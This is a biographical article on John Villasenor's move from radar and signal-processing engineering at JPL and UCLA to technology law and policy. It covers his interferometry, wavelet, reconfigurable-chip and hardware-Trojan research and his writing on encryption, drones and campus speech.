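# John Villasenor: from radar engineering at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory to technology law at UCLA

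## Education, posts and affiliations

John Villasenor is a professor of electrical engineering, law, public policy and management at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). His first field was signal processing, the mathematics and hardware that engineers use to extract, compress, transmit and protect information in signals such as radar echoes, images and video. Since about 2011 he has also worked on technology law, mainly on privacy, free expression, intellectual property, liability and AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, Villasenor (2023) advised a Senate subcommittee about patents for inventions that people make with AI, and in *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race*, Villasenor (2025) testified to a House subcommittee.

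An engineer's career is relevant to a discussion of AI law because many of the legal questions involve technical ones. Villasenor gave an example in UCLA Samueli's *Q&A with Professor John Villasenor*, an interview with his engineering school. Everyone agrees that algorithms should be unbiased, he said, but there are many ways to measure bias, and they are typically incompatible. A law that simply forbids biased algorithms therefore doesn't settle which measure to use, and someone who understands the mathematics has to help decide. His general case for engineers is fairly modest. When Fricano interviewed him for *UCLA Today*, a campus news outlet, Villasenor credited legislators, legal scholars and economists with valuable work on technology policy and said that engineers could add "complementary perspectives". That is a good reason to include engineers in policy discussions, though it doesn't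 establish that any particular legal conclusion of his is right.

Nearly all the public record of Villasenor's career comes from him or from institutions that gave him a post. Most of the dates come from two CVs. Brookings, a Washington think tank, hosts one from 2017. The chip company Qualcomm filed the other, which is undated, as an exhibit in a patent dispute with Apple that has a 2018 case number. The undated CV includes a citation figure "as of mid-2017", so Villasenor can't have written it much earlier.

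### From Virginia to UCLA

Villasenor entered the University of Virginia in 1982 and earned a B.S. in electrical engineering in 1985. He then earned an M.S. in 1986 and a Ph.D. in 1989 at Stanford, both also in electrical engineering. These dates appear in his 2017 CV and in his UCLA Law faculty profile, *John Villasenor*.

From 1990 to 1992 he worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, NASA's centre in Pasadena for robotic spacecraft and their instruments. He describes the job as developing new techniques for imaging and mapping the earth from space; much of this was radar work. UCLA Law's *UCLA Launches Institute to Explore Legal, Policy Impact of Emerging Tech* (2020) says he spent "several years" at the laboratory, but the dates on his CV allow anything from just over one year to just under three.

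He joined UCLA's engineering faculty in 1992 and has been at the university since. In the early 1990s he created and taught a graduate course on digital image processing, at a time when, he told Fricano, there weren't a lot of digital images. His other three titles came much later, one at a time. He began teaching technology policy at the Luskin School of Public Affairs after approaching its public policy department in 2011. An old World Economic Forum biography lists him only as a professor of electrical engineering and public policy. By the fall of 2015 he was also a professor of management and a visiting professor in the law school.

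Villasenor is a professor in four UCLA schools. UCLA faculty with appointments in several schools have a title in each and may teach in each. In the CV that Qualcomm filed, Villasenor listed classes on information processing in engineering and on technology policy in public affairs. He also listed one law course, "Digital Technologies and the Constitution", and one management course on intellectual property for technology entrepreneurs. Engineering appears to be his main appointment. The engineering school's own profile, UCLA Samueli's *John Villasenor*, lists him first as a professor of electrical and computer engineering, with public policy, management and law on the line below.

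The order of Villasenor's titles changes with the audience. The Luskin School lists public policy first. In his congressional testimony of 2023 and 2025, Villasenor listed law first and omitted management. A reader who knows him only from the hearings could easily take him for a law professor who also does some engineering. He was an engineer for about his first two decades at UCLA, and the law title is the most recent of the four.

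### Brookings, Hoover and Stanford

Since 2011 Villasenor has been a nonresident senior fellow at Brookings, which means he writes for the think tank while keeping his main job at UCLA. Brookings places him in its Governance Studies program and its Center for Technology Innovation. In 2017 he was also co-directing a Brookings project that assessed access to financial services in several dozen countries in the Americas, Africa and Asia.

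Villasenor's connection with the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford, began in 2014, when he took the first of his two roles there, as a National Fellow. The Hoover Institution's *About Our Fellows* describes the fellowship as an academic year at Hoover during which scholars are freed from their ordinary professional duties. Villasenor held it for two consecutive years, 2014–15 and 2015–16, which UCLA Samueli records as separate awards. He apparently kept some other duties, since the law school presented him as a visiting professor in the fall of 2015.

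Villasenor says he became a Hoover Visiting Fellow in 2016. Visiting fellows generally have jobs at other universities or policy institutes, and may work with Hoover's senior fellows, do their own research, give lectures or support conferences. The position was therefore a much lighter commitment than a National Fellowship, and Hoover's description of it includes no fixed term.

He is also an affiliate of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), a research centre within the university's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies (FSI). An affiliation usually connects a scholar to a centre's people and projects without making the centre an employer. Villasenor led a project on cybersecurity in critical infrastructure, with support from the Department of Homeland Security. In his 2017 CV he wrote that he directs the project. In his other CV he wrote that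 he has led it, which suggests that the work had ended by then. Stanford FSI's profile, *John Villasenor*, still lists him as an affiliate.

### Councils, committees and expert work

Villasenor belongs to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank and membership organisation for people who work on or around American foreign policy. He has been a life member since 2014, according to UCLA Samueli. He also served on two of the World Economic Forum's Global Agenda Councils, panels of outside specialists that each covered one topic. The Forum appointed him to the council on the intellectual property system in 2012, and he was its vice chair from 2013 to 2014. He sat on the cybersecurity council from mid-2014 to mid-2016.

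Such memberships are evidence of standing and contacts more than of work done. In the later of his CVs, Villasenor also reported work closer to lawmaking, on two study committees of the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for American states to adopt. One committee dealt with state regulation of driverless cars and the other with event data recorders in vehicles. Both subjects can affect who pays after a crash. He also developed an online course on patents, copyright, trademarks and trade secrets that the University of California adopted for its own use.

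Villasenor also reports giving expert testimony in intellectual property cases in federal district court, at the US International Trade Commission and before the US Patent and Trademark Office. One side usually retains such an expert. The Apple case is presumably an example, because a party to a patent proceeding would normally file a CV like his to show an expert's qualifications. He has about 20 patents issued in his name, by his own count, and has been active in early-stage venture capital since the 1990s.

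Congressional committees invite witnesses to help them think about policy, and those witnesses do not necessarily represent a client. Villasenor's CVs list five such appearances between 2013 and 2017, before the House Judiciary, House Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce committees. At the 2023 hearing, he told senators that his views were his own and not those of any institution. Such statements are a better guide to his policy positions than his work as an expert in patent cases. A party to a patent case picks its expert for a technical question, so the choice is poor evidence of what the expert thinks the law should be.

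### A professor of law without a law degree

Neither CV includes a law degree, and the law school's profile lists the same three degrees from Virginia and Stanford. This is unusual for a law professor, though not unique at UCLA. In 2021 the school published *UCLA Law Welcomes 16 New Faculty Members*, which gave everyone's degrees. Two of the sixteen had none in law: Mario Biagioli, who came from a post in history and science studies as well as law, and the economist Kimberly Clausing. Teaching and writing about law does not require permission to practise it, which the state bar grants.

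Villasenor's law title at UCLA changed from visiting professor to professor. UCLA Law (2015) introduced him in the school's fall 2015 magazine as a visiting professor of law who was already professor of electrical engineering, public policy and management at the same university. Visiting professors normally come from another institution for a limited time, and the other visitors on the same page had careers at other law schools. Villasenor used the visiting title in the 2017 CV and in the one from the Apple case. On 16 January 2020, UCLA Law called him "professor of electrical engineering, public policy, law and management" in its announcement of the new institute.

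The change came between mid-2017 and January 2020, though the exact year isn't clear. Villasenor isn't on the school's list of new faculty, which covers tenured and tenure-track appointments from 2018 to 2021, most likely because he was not a new hire. All sixteen people on the list came to UCLA from other employers, whereas he had been a professor there since 1992 and was adding a title. On the day the institute launched, its largest named funder, the Charles Koch Foundation, likewise described him in *UCLA Brings Together Engineering and Law Scholars* (2020) as a professor of electrical engineering "with faculty appointments in law and policy".

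Some sources still give his old title. *John Villasenor*, his contributor page on the national security law website Lawfare, lists him as a visiting professor of law and a Visiting Fellow at Hoover. The Hoover post began in 2016, so the biography probably describes his position at some time between 2016 and the end of 2019.

### Where the official profiles disagree

Institutions' pages also differ on whether he still has a post at Hoover and whether he directs or co-directs the UCLA Institute for Technology, Law and Policy, which he founded as a joint venture of the law and engineering schools.

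| Profile | Title at the UCLA institute | Hoover post |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA Law | Faculty co-director | None |
| UCLA Samueli (engineering) | Founder and faculty co-director | National Fellow, 2014–15 and 2015–16 |
| UCLA Luskin (public affairs) | None | National Fellow, as a current post |
| Brookings | Co-director | None |
| Stanford FSI | Director | None |
| Lawfare | None | Visiting Fellow |

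The Luskin School's entry on Villasenor's Hoover affiliation is almost certainly out of date, because a National Fellowship lasts an academic year and, by his own dates, his second one ended in 2016. His Visiting Fellowship probably lapsed before 2020. He described it as continuing in his CV from the Apple case, but UCLA's January 2020 announcement mentioned Brookings and the Council on Foreign Relations and left out Hoover. Stanford's international studies institute also leaves it out, although one would expect Stanford to mention a Stanford post. The Hoover Institution's description of its visiting fellows names no individuals, so his present status there remains unconfirmed.

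Sources disagree about Villasenor's title at the UCLA institute because the title changed. When the institute launched in January 2020, he and the law professor Richard Re were co-directors. By the fall, when UCLA Law Magazine reprinted the launch story as *UCLA Launches Institute to Explore Legal, Policy Impact of Emerging Tech* (2020), the story no longer named Re and listed Villasenor as director. Mark McKenna, a scholar of intellectual property, joined the law faculty in 2021 and at some point became the other co-director. Villasenor was using the title of co-director again by the Senate hearing of June 2023. Stanford's "director" was correct for a while, but nobody there seems to have updated it.

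On its page about the institute, UCLA Samueli, the engineering school, calls McKenna "co-director" in the heading but "Director" in the line underneath. The institute's own staff list is the better authority. As of December 2026, the UCLA Institute for Technology, Law & Policy's *Engage With ITLP* lists McKenna and Villasenor as faculty co-directors and Julia Powles, who arrived in 2025, as executive director.

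## Radar and signal processing, 1986 to 2011

Villasenor published his first paper in September 1986, as a graduate student at Stanford. It described a fast way to compute the two-dimensional Hartley transform, a mathematical tool that one of his co-authors, the Stanford electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell, had brought into computing a few years earlier. The two later used the same transform in experiments with light and microwaves.

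### The Hartley transform

Engineers often describe a signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The standard method, the Fourier transform, yields two numbers for each frequency, which together give the wave's strength and its phase (where its peaks fall). The Hartley transform yields only one. For a signal $f(x)$ and a frequency $s$, it is

$$H(s) = \int f(x)\,[\cos(2\pi s x) + \sin(2\pi s x)]\,dx$$

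The Fourier transform keeps the cosine and sine parts separate. For a real-valued signal, adding them into a single function $H$ loses no information. The cosine part is the same at $s$ and $-s$, while the sine part changes sign, so we can recover both parts by adding and subtracting the values of $H$ at those two frequencies.

In optics, this helps with a basic limitation of detectors, which measure only the intensity of light, the squared magnitude of its amplitude. If a detector reads 9, the amplitude could be any of infinitely many complex numbers of magnitude 3 when the light carries a Fourier transform, but only 3 or −3 when it carries a Hartley transform. Villasenor (1994), in *Optical Hartley transforms*, argued that an unknown sign is much easier to resolve than an unknown phase.

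A lens produces a Fourier transform. An experimenter can turn that into a Hartley transform by splitting the light into two copies, rotating one by half a turn and recombining them with a quarter-wavelength delay. In *Nature* in December 1987, Villasenor and Bracewell reported using an analogue Hartley transform to obtain the phase of light. Their second *Nature* paper, in October 1988, applied the transform to microwave imaging without a lens. Bracewell (1994), in *Aspects of the Hartley transform*, discussed how to find the phase of microwaves from measurements of amplitude alone, which allows simpler equipment.

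### Two radar passes over the same ground

At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, from 1990 to 1992, Villasenor worked with radar receivers that record phase. An imaging radar on a satellite looks sideways at the ground and stores the strength and phase of the echo from each small patch. Because the pulse travels out and back, moving a patch half a wavelength further away shifts its phase by a full cycle. A single phase reading gives almost no information about distance, because the number of whole cycles before it is unknown, but the difference between two readings is much more useful.

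Suppose the satellite passes the same place twice, on tracks a few hundred metres apart. Engineers call the gap the baseline. The distances from a patch to the two tracks differ slightly, and the difference depends on how high the patch is. A change in the phase difference, $\Delta\phi$, therefore gives a change in height:

$$\Delta h = \frac{\lambda\, r \sin\theta}{4\pi B_\perp}\,\Delta\phi$$

Here $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $r$ the distance to the ground, $\theta$ the angle of the beam from the vertical and $B_\perp$ the part of the baseline at right angles to the beam. For the satellite Villasenor used, with a baseline of 484 metres, one full cycle corresponds to roughly 80 metres of height.

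The same measurement can also detect motion. If a hillside moves towards the radar between passes, the phase at every point on it changes by one full cycle for each half wavelength of movement. A single pair of passes combines this change with the effect of height. Zebker and colleagues studied ground displacement in an earthquake using two pairs with one pass in common, which lets an analyst remove the effect of height and keep the movement.

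This works only if the two echoes match. Each patch contains many scatterers, such as stones, branches and lumps of soil, and their reflections add up to an echo that looks random. But if nothing moves and the radar returns to the same spot, it receives the same echo again. Engineers measure the match by the correlation, $\rho$, which is 1 for identical echoes and 0 for unrelated ones.

### Why the echoes stop matching

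Zebker and Villasenor (1992), in *Decorrelation in Interferometric Radar Echoes*, wanted to separate changes on the ground from effects of the instrument. They showed that the total correlation is a product:

$$\rho_{\text{total}} = \rho_{\text{thermal}} \cdot \rho_{\text{spatial}} \cdot \rho_{\text{temporal}}$$

An analyst who measures the total and can calculate the first two factors gets the third by division.

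The thermal factor covers noise in the receiver. Zebker and Villasenor modelled each echo as a shared signal plus independent noise, so the correlation is the share of the power that both echoes have in common:

$$\rho_{\text{thermal}} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{SNR}^{-1}}$$

SNR is the ratio of signal power to noise power. At a ratio of 10, noise alone reduces the correlation to 0.91.

The spatial factor covers viewing geometry. From a slightly different angle, the scatterers in a patch line up differently and their reflections add up to a different total. The correlation falls in a straight line as the difference in angle, $\delta\theta$, grows:

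$$\rho_{\text{spatial}} = 1 - \frac{2\cos\theta\,|\delta\theta|\,R_y}{\lambda}$$

$R_y$ is the width of the smallest patch the radar can resolve, measured on the ground across the track. For a horizontal baseline, the correlation reaches zero at a critical length

$$B_c = \frac{\lambda r}{2R_y\cos^2\theta}$$

*Radar Interferometry Part8* (2010), a set of teaching slides from IEEE GRSS, an engineering society for remote sensing, gives a formula that measures the baseline at right angles to the beam and the resolution along the beam. Converting these measurements to those used in the 1992 formula gives the same answer, which supports the earlier formula. In both, longer wavelengths and finer resolution allow a longer baseline.

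Tracks that are not parallel cause a related loss, because they slightly rotate the patch relative to the radar. In Zebker and Villasenor's simulation, the echoes became almost unrelated after a rotation of 2.8° at a wavelength of 24 cm, or 0.7° at 5.66 cm. Their satellite's tracks were parallel to within 0.02°, so they could ignore this effect.

The temporal factor covers change on the ground. If each scatterer moves independently, by random amounts that follow a bell curve with typical size $\sigma_y$ horizontally and $\sigma_z$ vertically, then

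$$\rho_{\text{temporal}} = \exp\left\{-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{4\pi}{\lambda}\right)^2\left(\sigma_y^2\sin^2\theta + \sigma_z^2\cos^2\theta\right)\right\}$$

If leaves move 1 cm in both directions, the sine and cosine terms add up to 1, so the viewing angle has no effect. At a wavelength of 24 cm, the exponent is −0.14 and the correlation stays high, at about 0.87. At 6 cm, the exponent is sixteen times as large, because it varies with the inverse square of the wavelength, and the correlation falls to about 0.11.

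Vertical movement changed the distance to the radar more than horizontal movement did, because the satellite radar in Zebker and Villasenor's study pointed 23° from the vertical. If the same 1 cm of movement is purely horizontal, the formula gives a correlation of 0.98 at a wavelength of 24 cm and 0.72 at 6 cm. The greater effect of vertical movement is one reason to expect lower correlation over forests, where scatterers sit at many heights and can move up and down.

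### Death Valley and Oregon

Zebker and Villasenor tested the theory on data from the SEASAT satellite, whose radar had a wavelength of about 24 cm. The satellite orbited at 800 km and passed over nearly the same track every three days. Seven passes between 20 September and 8 October 1978 gave 21 possible pairs, with baselines from about 50 to 1,100 metres.

Zebker and Villasenor used the bare floor of Death Valley to check the geometry, since almost nothing there changes in three weeks. The correlation fell roughly in a straight line with baseline, but faster than predicted. The data implied a critical baseline of 3,200 metres, compared with 4,500 in theory. They called this "very rough agreement" and suspected noise from the processing or a radar with poorer resolution than they had assumed. They used the measured 3,200 metres from then on, which kept these unexplained losses from being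 mistaken for changes on the ground.

They then turned to central Oregon, where forest stands next to old lava flows. After they divided out the effects of noise and geometry, the forest's correlation fell steadily to 0.5 over 18 days, while Death Valley's stayed at 1. Moving branches could explain the forest's decline, but the lava's was harder to explain. The lava started with a higher correlation than the forest but lost it at about the same rate, although much of it was bare rock. Zebker and Villasenor visited the site to rule out vegetation, and the weather had been dry. A satellite fault was unlikely, because the satellite had passed over Death Valley within three minutes of Oregon on the same orbits. They left open whether the lava had really changed or some error affected only the Oregon images.

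For the height map they chose two passes three days apart with a 484-metre baseline. The figures show how the factors combine:

| | Lava | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial correlation | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Temporal correlation | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Total correlation | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Random phase error | 7° | 12° |
| Random height error | 1.5 m | 2.6 m |

The paper's abstract swaps the two height errors, but its main text and summary match the table. Averaging 16 neighbouring cells kept the phase errors this small. The approximate formula in a companion set of slides, IEEE GRSS's *Radar Interferometry Part7* (2010), gives similar phase errors of 7° and 11° for the same correlations.

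The height errors account only for random noise. Zebker and Villasenor estimated that the map's real accuracy was several times worse, mostly because they did not know the baseline exactly. They concluded that if the passes are only a few days apart, changes on the ground add little to the total error, even over heavy forest. A single satellite on a repeating orbit could therefore map wooded country without a second antenna.

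Other researchers soon adopted the breakdown. Allen (1995) took his list of the sources of decorrelation (baseline, rotation and surface motion) directly from the paper. By 2010 the IEEE slides presented thermal, baseline and rotational decorrelation as separate effects. Stanford University reprinted the whole paper in its radar course material, though this is weaker evidence of wider influence because Zebker works at Stanford. These uses show that the result became standard teaching, but they are less informative about how researchers now model change on the ground. The noise and geometry formulas should apply to any radar satellite that repeats its track. The temporal formula is a rougher guide because it assumes independent movements that follow a bell curve, and real branches and soil don't move that way. Zebker and Villasenor offered it only as a sample calculation.

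### Choosing a wavelet filter

At UCLA Villasenor turned to image compression. A wavelet coder passes an image through a pair of filters that split it into a coarse version and the fine detail, then splits the coarse version again, and so on. Most of the detail values are close to zero, so they take little space to store. A second pair of filters rebuilds the image. In the early 1990s it wasn't obvious how to choose the filters.

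One common guide to choosing a wavelet filter was regularity, a measure of how smooth the underlying wavelet is. Villasenor, Belzer and Liao (1995) found in *Wavelet filter evaluation for image compression* that regularity only partly predicted compression performance. They added two tests that engineers use on many other systems. The impulse response shows what happens to a single bright point, and the step response shows what happens to a sharp edge, where a poor filter can leave visible ripples.

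A wavelet coder discards samples at every level, so if a point moves by one pixel, the output may change shape as well as position. With $L$ levels, the response depends on where the point falls in a repeating grid of $2^L$ by $2^L$ pixels, so three levels give 64 cases. Villasenor and his co-authors took this into account when they evaluated every minimum-order biorthogonal filter bank with fewer than 36 coefficients in all, more than 4,300 candidates. No single filter was best overall, and they published a selection of the strongest, some already known and others new. An exhaustive search like this is more convincing than a comparison of a few favourites, although it covers only this one family of filters.

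He kept working with wavelets for years, on medical scans and seismic data, and later on the use of JPEG 2000, a wavelet-based image format, in digital cinema.

### Chips that change their circuits

Video compression takes a lot of arithmetic. A general-purpose processor can do any of it but is relatively slow, while a custom chip is fast but its circuits are fixed. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a compromise between the two, a chip whose logic blocks and connections the user can rewire by sending it new settings.

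In *Video communications using rapidly reconfigurable hardware*, Villasenor, Jones and Schoner (1995) rewired a reconfigurable chip while it was running. Video coding has several stages, so they used the same hardware for each one, reconfiguring it in between. This reduces the chip area roughly in proportion to the number of stages, but the system loses time at each change and needs extra memory and control circuits. TCFPGA describes the paper in its FPGA reading list as an early demonstration of the idea.

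Villasenor and his UCLA colleague William Mangione-Smith explained the approach to general readers in *Configurable Computing* (Scientific American, 1997) and recommended it for pattern recognition, image processing and encryption. Wadhawan's *Reconfigurable Computers and Machines That Can Evolve* (2013) retells their best example, a single-chip video transmitter that reconfigured itself four times per frame. The chip stored the incoming picture, applied two image-processing steps in turn, and then became a modem to send the result.

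In its summary, the magazine promised "a new era in computer design". Specialists were more cautious. In a December 1997 article, Mangione-Smith and Hutchings asked whether research could overcome the lack of commercial uses. FPGAs eventually found a large market, and by 2015 they were common in signal processing, cryptography and networking. Their success supports the case for flexible chips in general. It is weaker support for rewiring a chip several times per video frame, since many users benefit from an FPGA without changing it that often.

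### Video, codes and the size of the output

Compressed video is also hard to send over a poor connection. The coder uses short codes for common values and long ones for rare values, so one wrong bit can make the receiver lose track of where each code starts and misread everything after it. From 1997 Villasenor and his student Jiangtao Wen published codes that a receiver can read in either direction, so it can start from the far end and recover the data beyond the damage. In 1998 he co-wrote a paper on error-resilient extensions to H.324, an international standard for video calls. He also reports contributing to standards organisations and industry consortia, but his CV doesn't list the standards or what they adopted from him.

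In the 2000s, much of Villasenor's work was on error-correcting codes and the hardware to run them. Good codes fail so rarely that testing them takes an enormous number of trials, and he and his co-authors designed circuits that generate random noise fast enough for these tests. By the end of the decade, he was also working on chips that resist hidden malicious circuits.

In his CV from the Apple case, Villasenor counted nearly 200 academic papers, alongside his 20 or so US patents. He gave his h-index as 49 in mid-2017, meaning that 49 of his papers had at least 49 citations each. This is a substantial record for an engineer, but nearly all the papers have co-authors, and an h-index doesn't separate their contributions. He also listed the *Scientific American* article among his journal papers, noting that it isn't really one but that academics had cited it very widely. Only seven of the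 184 numbered entries are in law publications, the earliest from 2012.

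## The move into policy and law, 2011 to 2020

One of Villasenor's first policy papers was about malicious circuits hidden in chip designs, a problem he was already working on as an engineer. Engineers call these circuits hardware Trojans. Companies that design chips get large parts of each design from outside suppliers, and a supplier, one of its employees or a hacker who gets into its computers could hide a Trojan in those parts. Between 2009 and 2011 Villasenor and his colleagues published papers on chips that defend themselves against such circuits.

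In May 2011 he wrote about the same threat for Brookings, which described him only as a professor of electrical engineering and director of an image communications laboratory. By the time Brookings published his second paper on the subject, *Compromised By Design?* (2013), he was also a professor of public policy and a nonresident senior fellow there.

### Chips that police their own parts

A modern chip combines a processor, memory controllers, a radio and other blocks, which exchange data over shared wiring called a bus. Only one block can control the bus at a time. That block can lock the bus while it finishes an urgent job, and a block that is slow to respond can signal it to wait. For example, if the bus runs at 200 MHz and the memory at 50 MHz, the memory controller may signal a wait of four clock cycles. Sharing the bus this way works only if the blocks use locks and waits cooperatively.

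*A Trojan-resistant system-on-chip bus architecture* (Kim, Villasenor and Koc, 2009) describes a bus designed to keep working when a block connected to it is malicious. A related patent, *Trojan-resistant bus architecture and methods*, sets out the details. A malicious block could freeze the whole chip by locking the bus indefinitely or requesting an endless wait, so the bus counts the cycles each lock or wait lasts and cancels it once the count passes a threshold. A malicious block could also try to read restricted addresses, so the bus checks each request against a forbidden range and diverts any that fall within it to an empty dummy block. It then records which block was responsible and alerts the processor, which can reset that block or cut its power.

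These additions took only 426 logic gates on a test chip of about 4 million, or roughly 0.01%. The inventors ran simulated attacks on an emulation board, and the bus detected and stopped them. However, the tests covered only the kinds of attack the bus was designed to catch. A Trojan that leaked data through permitted requests, or released each lock just below the threshold, could presumably still get through. If the chip needs the malicious block to function, switching that block off also gives the attacker what he wanted.

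In *A System-On-Chip Bus Architecture for Thwarting Integrated Circuit Trojan Horses*, Kim and Villasenor (2011) argued for defences that work while the chip is running. Most research aimed to find Trojans during testing, but chips had become so large and used so many outside designs that some Trojans were statistically bound to escape detection.

### What he asked of government

In *Ensuring Hardware Cybersecurity* (2011), Villasenor used an example to explain the testing problem to policy readers. A supplier provides a circuit block that adds six to any number. The buyer tries a hundred thousand inputs and gets the right answer every time, but the block contains a hidden circuit that launches an attack when it receives the number 126,321,204. With 32-bit inputs, there are about 4.3 billion possibilities, so a hundred thousand random tests have roughly a 1 in 43,000 chance of finding the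 trigger. Engineers could test every input to a simple adder, but real blocks also store earlier inputs, and there are soon too many combinations to test. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, quoted the example in *Cyber Supply Chain Security*, which suggests that it was effective with its intended audience.

Villasenor wanted the government to decide in advance which agency would lead the response to a hardware attack, and to set up procedures for reporting one. He also proposed a government database of chip suppliers. If a supplier turned out to be corrupt, officials could find every other chip containing that supplier's designs almost at once, a search that might otherwise take weeks. Companies treat their supplier lists as secret, so he suggested several layers of encryption that would allow tracing without exposing the rest of the list.

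He wanted industry to set stricter limits on which engineers can see which parts of a design, test for deliberate attacks, and build in defences like those his own group had designed. He acknowledged that the defensive circuits would themselves have to be free of Trojans, and thought a small group of trusted engineers should design them in-house.

In the 2013 paper, Villasenor concentrated on military equipment. He added a call for procurement incentives that would give suppliers who reduced the risk a better chance of winning government business. He also argued that the Defense Department had paid too much attention to where chips are made and too little to who designs them. In his view, bringing design work back to the United States wouldn't solve the problem, because hackers and corrupt insiders can operate anywhere.

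His evidence that attacks would happen was indirect. He reasoned that hundreds of thousands of people design chips, so even if only 0.1% would consider corrupting one, that is hundreds of people. The 0.1% is an assumption, and he conceded that there had been no string of publicly disclosed cases in defence hardware. He also wrote that software would remain the bigger weakness. His indirect evidence is enough to justify a response plan, which costs little even if nobody ever needs it. The supplier database would need a stronger case, since companies would have to report to it continuously.

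### The 2011 course and his reasons

In 2011, Villasenor approached UCLA's public policy department and offered to create a course on technology policy. Albert Carnesale, a former UCLA chancellor on the department's faculty, was also interested, and they created and taught the course together. Its topics included digital privacy, climate change, drones, nuclear proliferation and genetic testing. Students came from law, medicine, management and engineering as well as public affairs.

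Villasenor explained the move to Fricano by calling engineering and public policy "an obvious combination", because the systems that engineers build so profoundly affect the broader culture. He was surprised that more engineers weren't doing the same. He admitted that his topics, which by then included drones, virtual currencies and medical imaging, might seem unrelated, but said that all of them were about information and how people acquire, process, store, secure and move it. That is close to a definition of signal processing, so by his own account he was extending his old field into policy.

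Fricano's interview is undated but almost certainly took place between January and March 2014. Villasenor spoke of a cloud computing panel as already over, which the Daily Bruin's *Professor explores public policy for digital age* (2013) had announced for the first week of December. He had taught one course in the fall, was teaching the policy course "this quarter" and would teach another in the spring, so the interview must have been in the winter quarter. He and Carnesale were teaching the policy course for the third time, so they probably first taught it in early 2012.

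The dates and the subject matter suggest that chip security led Villasenor into policy, though he didn't tell Fricano that it had. A profile in the Daily Bruin, the student newspaper, supports the inference. He told the paper that he was studying how to design a chip that can't launch a cyberattack and how to secure a supply chain that spreads across many companies and countries.

By August 2013, according to UCLA Luskin's *In Profile* (2013), he was also directing a new Digital Technologies Initiative at the Luskin Center for Innovation and writing often for *Forbes* and *The Atlantic*. He said he wrote journalism because very few people read technical journals. He found it harder than academic writing, because general readers can't fill in the gaps.

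### Passwords and the Fifth Amendment

In 2012, Villasenor published his first law article, written with Vivek Mohan, on the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution. The amendment bars the government from forcing people to be witnesses against themselves in criminal cases. This protection covers only testimony, meaning acts that communicate what is in someone's mind. Police can generally compel a suspect to give a fingerprint because it does not communicate the suspect's thoughts.

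Handing over documents is a harder case. A suspect who produces a letter on demand in effect admits that the letter exists, that he has it and that it is the one the police asked for. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that if the government already knows these things, the admission adds nothing and the suspect can't refuse. Lawyers call this the foregone conclusion doctrine. It is difficult to apply to an encrypted laptop, because the police may not know what files it contains even if they know the suspect can unlock it.

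In *Decrypting the Fifth Amendment*, Mohan and Villasenor argued that technology had outgrown the Court's decisions. The rules were made for paper, but nearly all documents were now digital and many were encrypted. Mohan and Villasenor called for clarifying the scope of the foregone conclusion doctrine and revisiting the definition of a testimonial act before new technologies destroyed the privilege against self-incrimination.

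The legal scholar Orin Kerr (2018) later proposed a rule that is simpler and better for the police. In *Compelled Decryption and the Privilege Against Self-Incrimination*, he argued that entering a password implies only one statement, "I know the password". If the government can prove independently that the suspect knows it, the suspect has to unlock the device, whatever is on it. Kerr disagreed with Mohan and Villasenor partly about which side technology has helped. They feared that it would weaken the suspect's privilege, while he pointed out that nearly everyone now carries a device with an extraordinarily powerful lock.

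### Drones, the Fourth Amendment and Congress

In February 2012 President Obama signed a law that required the Federal Aviation Administration to plan for drones in American airspace. A month later, Villasenor appeared on the public radio programme *Fresh Air* to explain what drones would be able to see (KAZU, *Drones Over America*, 2012). The *Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy* published his article on the subject in 2013.

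In *Observations from above*, Villasenor asked how well existing law would protect privacy from government and private drones. The main protection against government drones is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. He noted that the Supreme Court had never considered drones but had decided several relevant cases. In *Dow Chemical* (1986), the Court allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to photograph a chemical plant from an aircraft without a warrant. In *Kyllo* (2001), it held that police needed a warrant to point a thermal camera at a house. In *Jones* (2012), it held that police had carried out a search when they attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for four weeks.

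Villasenor argued that the Constitution would protect people from government drones better than most people realised. *Kyllo* and *Jones* support him, but not decisively. The Court's reasoning in *Kyllo* depended partly on thermal cameras being rare among the public, so the protection could weaken as drones become common. The majority in *Jones* relied on the police having physically attached a tracker to a car, and a drone can follow a car without touching it.

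He cited the article in *Eyes in the Sky*, his May 2013 testimony to the House Judiciary Committee. He asked legislators for balance, saying that the privacy concerns about drones and the benefits were both real, but that the concerns were increasingly well recognised while far fewer people understood the benefits. He thought new laws should allow for uncertainty, because nobody can reliably predict how a fast-changing technology will develop.

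When he appeared before Congress again on 24 March 2015, he reused a small part of the article and of that testimony, as he acknowledged in a footnote (Villasenor, 2015). In November 2015 he testified to a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee on the uses and economic impacts of drones, and UCLA Samueli lists this testimony among his notable publications. At least three of his five appearances before Congress between 2013 and 2017 were therefore about drones.

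Six days after the March hearing, the Congressional Research Service's *Domestic Drones and Privacy* (2015) reported that Congress had passed no law explicitly regulating the effects of drone flights on privacy. The courts had not yet had occasion to rule on drone surveillance either, so Villasenor's reading of the Fourth Amendment was still a prediction two years after his article.

### Five more law papers

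Villasenor is the sole author of six of the seven law papers on his CV from the Apple case, in contrast to his engineering work. After the drone article, he wrote about the resale of digital goods, trade secrets, and the role of intent in protected speech. A fourth paper, from 2016, is the closest to his engineering work and presents a probability model of how often universities wrongly find students responsible under Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education.

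Many universities decided such cases on the preponderance of the evidence, which requires only that the accusation be more likely true than not. If a panel correctly puts the chance of guilt at 60% in each of 100 cases, it will find against all 100 students, about 40 of whom will be innocent. Mathematics can be used to estimate the number of wrong findings, but not to decide how many are acceptable in order to avoid dismissing true complaints. The last of the seven papers, from 2018, grew out of a survey of students.

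### A survey of students

In August 2017 Villasenor surveyed 1,500 undergraduates at American four-year colleges about free expression, with money from the Charles Koch Foundation. He published the main results through Brookings the next month. When he asked whether the First Amendment protects hate speech, 44% said no and 39% said yes. It generally does, since the Supreme Court recognises no general exception for hate speech. He also found that 51% thought it acceptable for students to shout down an offensive speaker so that the audience couldn't hear, and 19% thought it acceptable to use violence to stop the speech.

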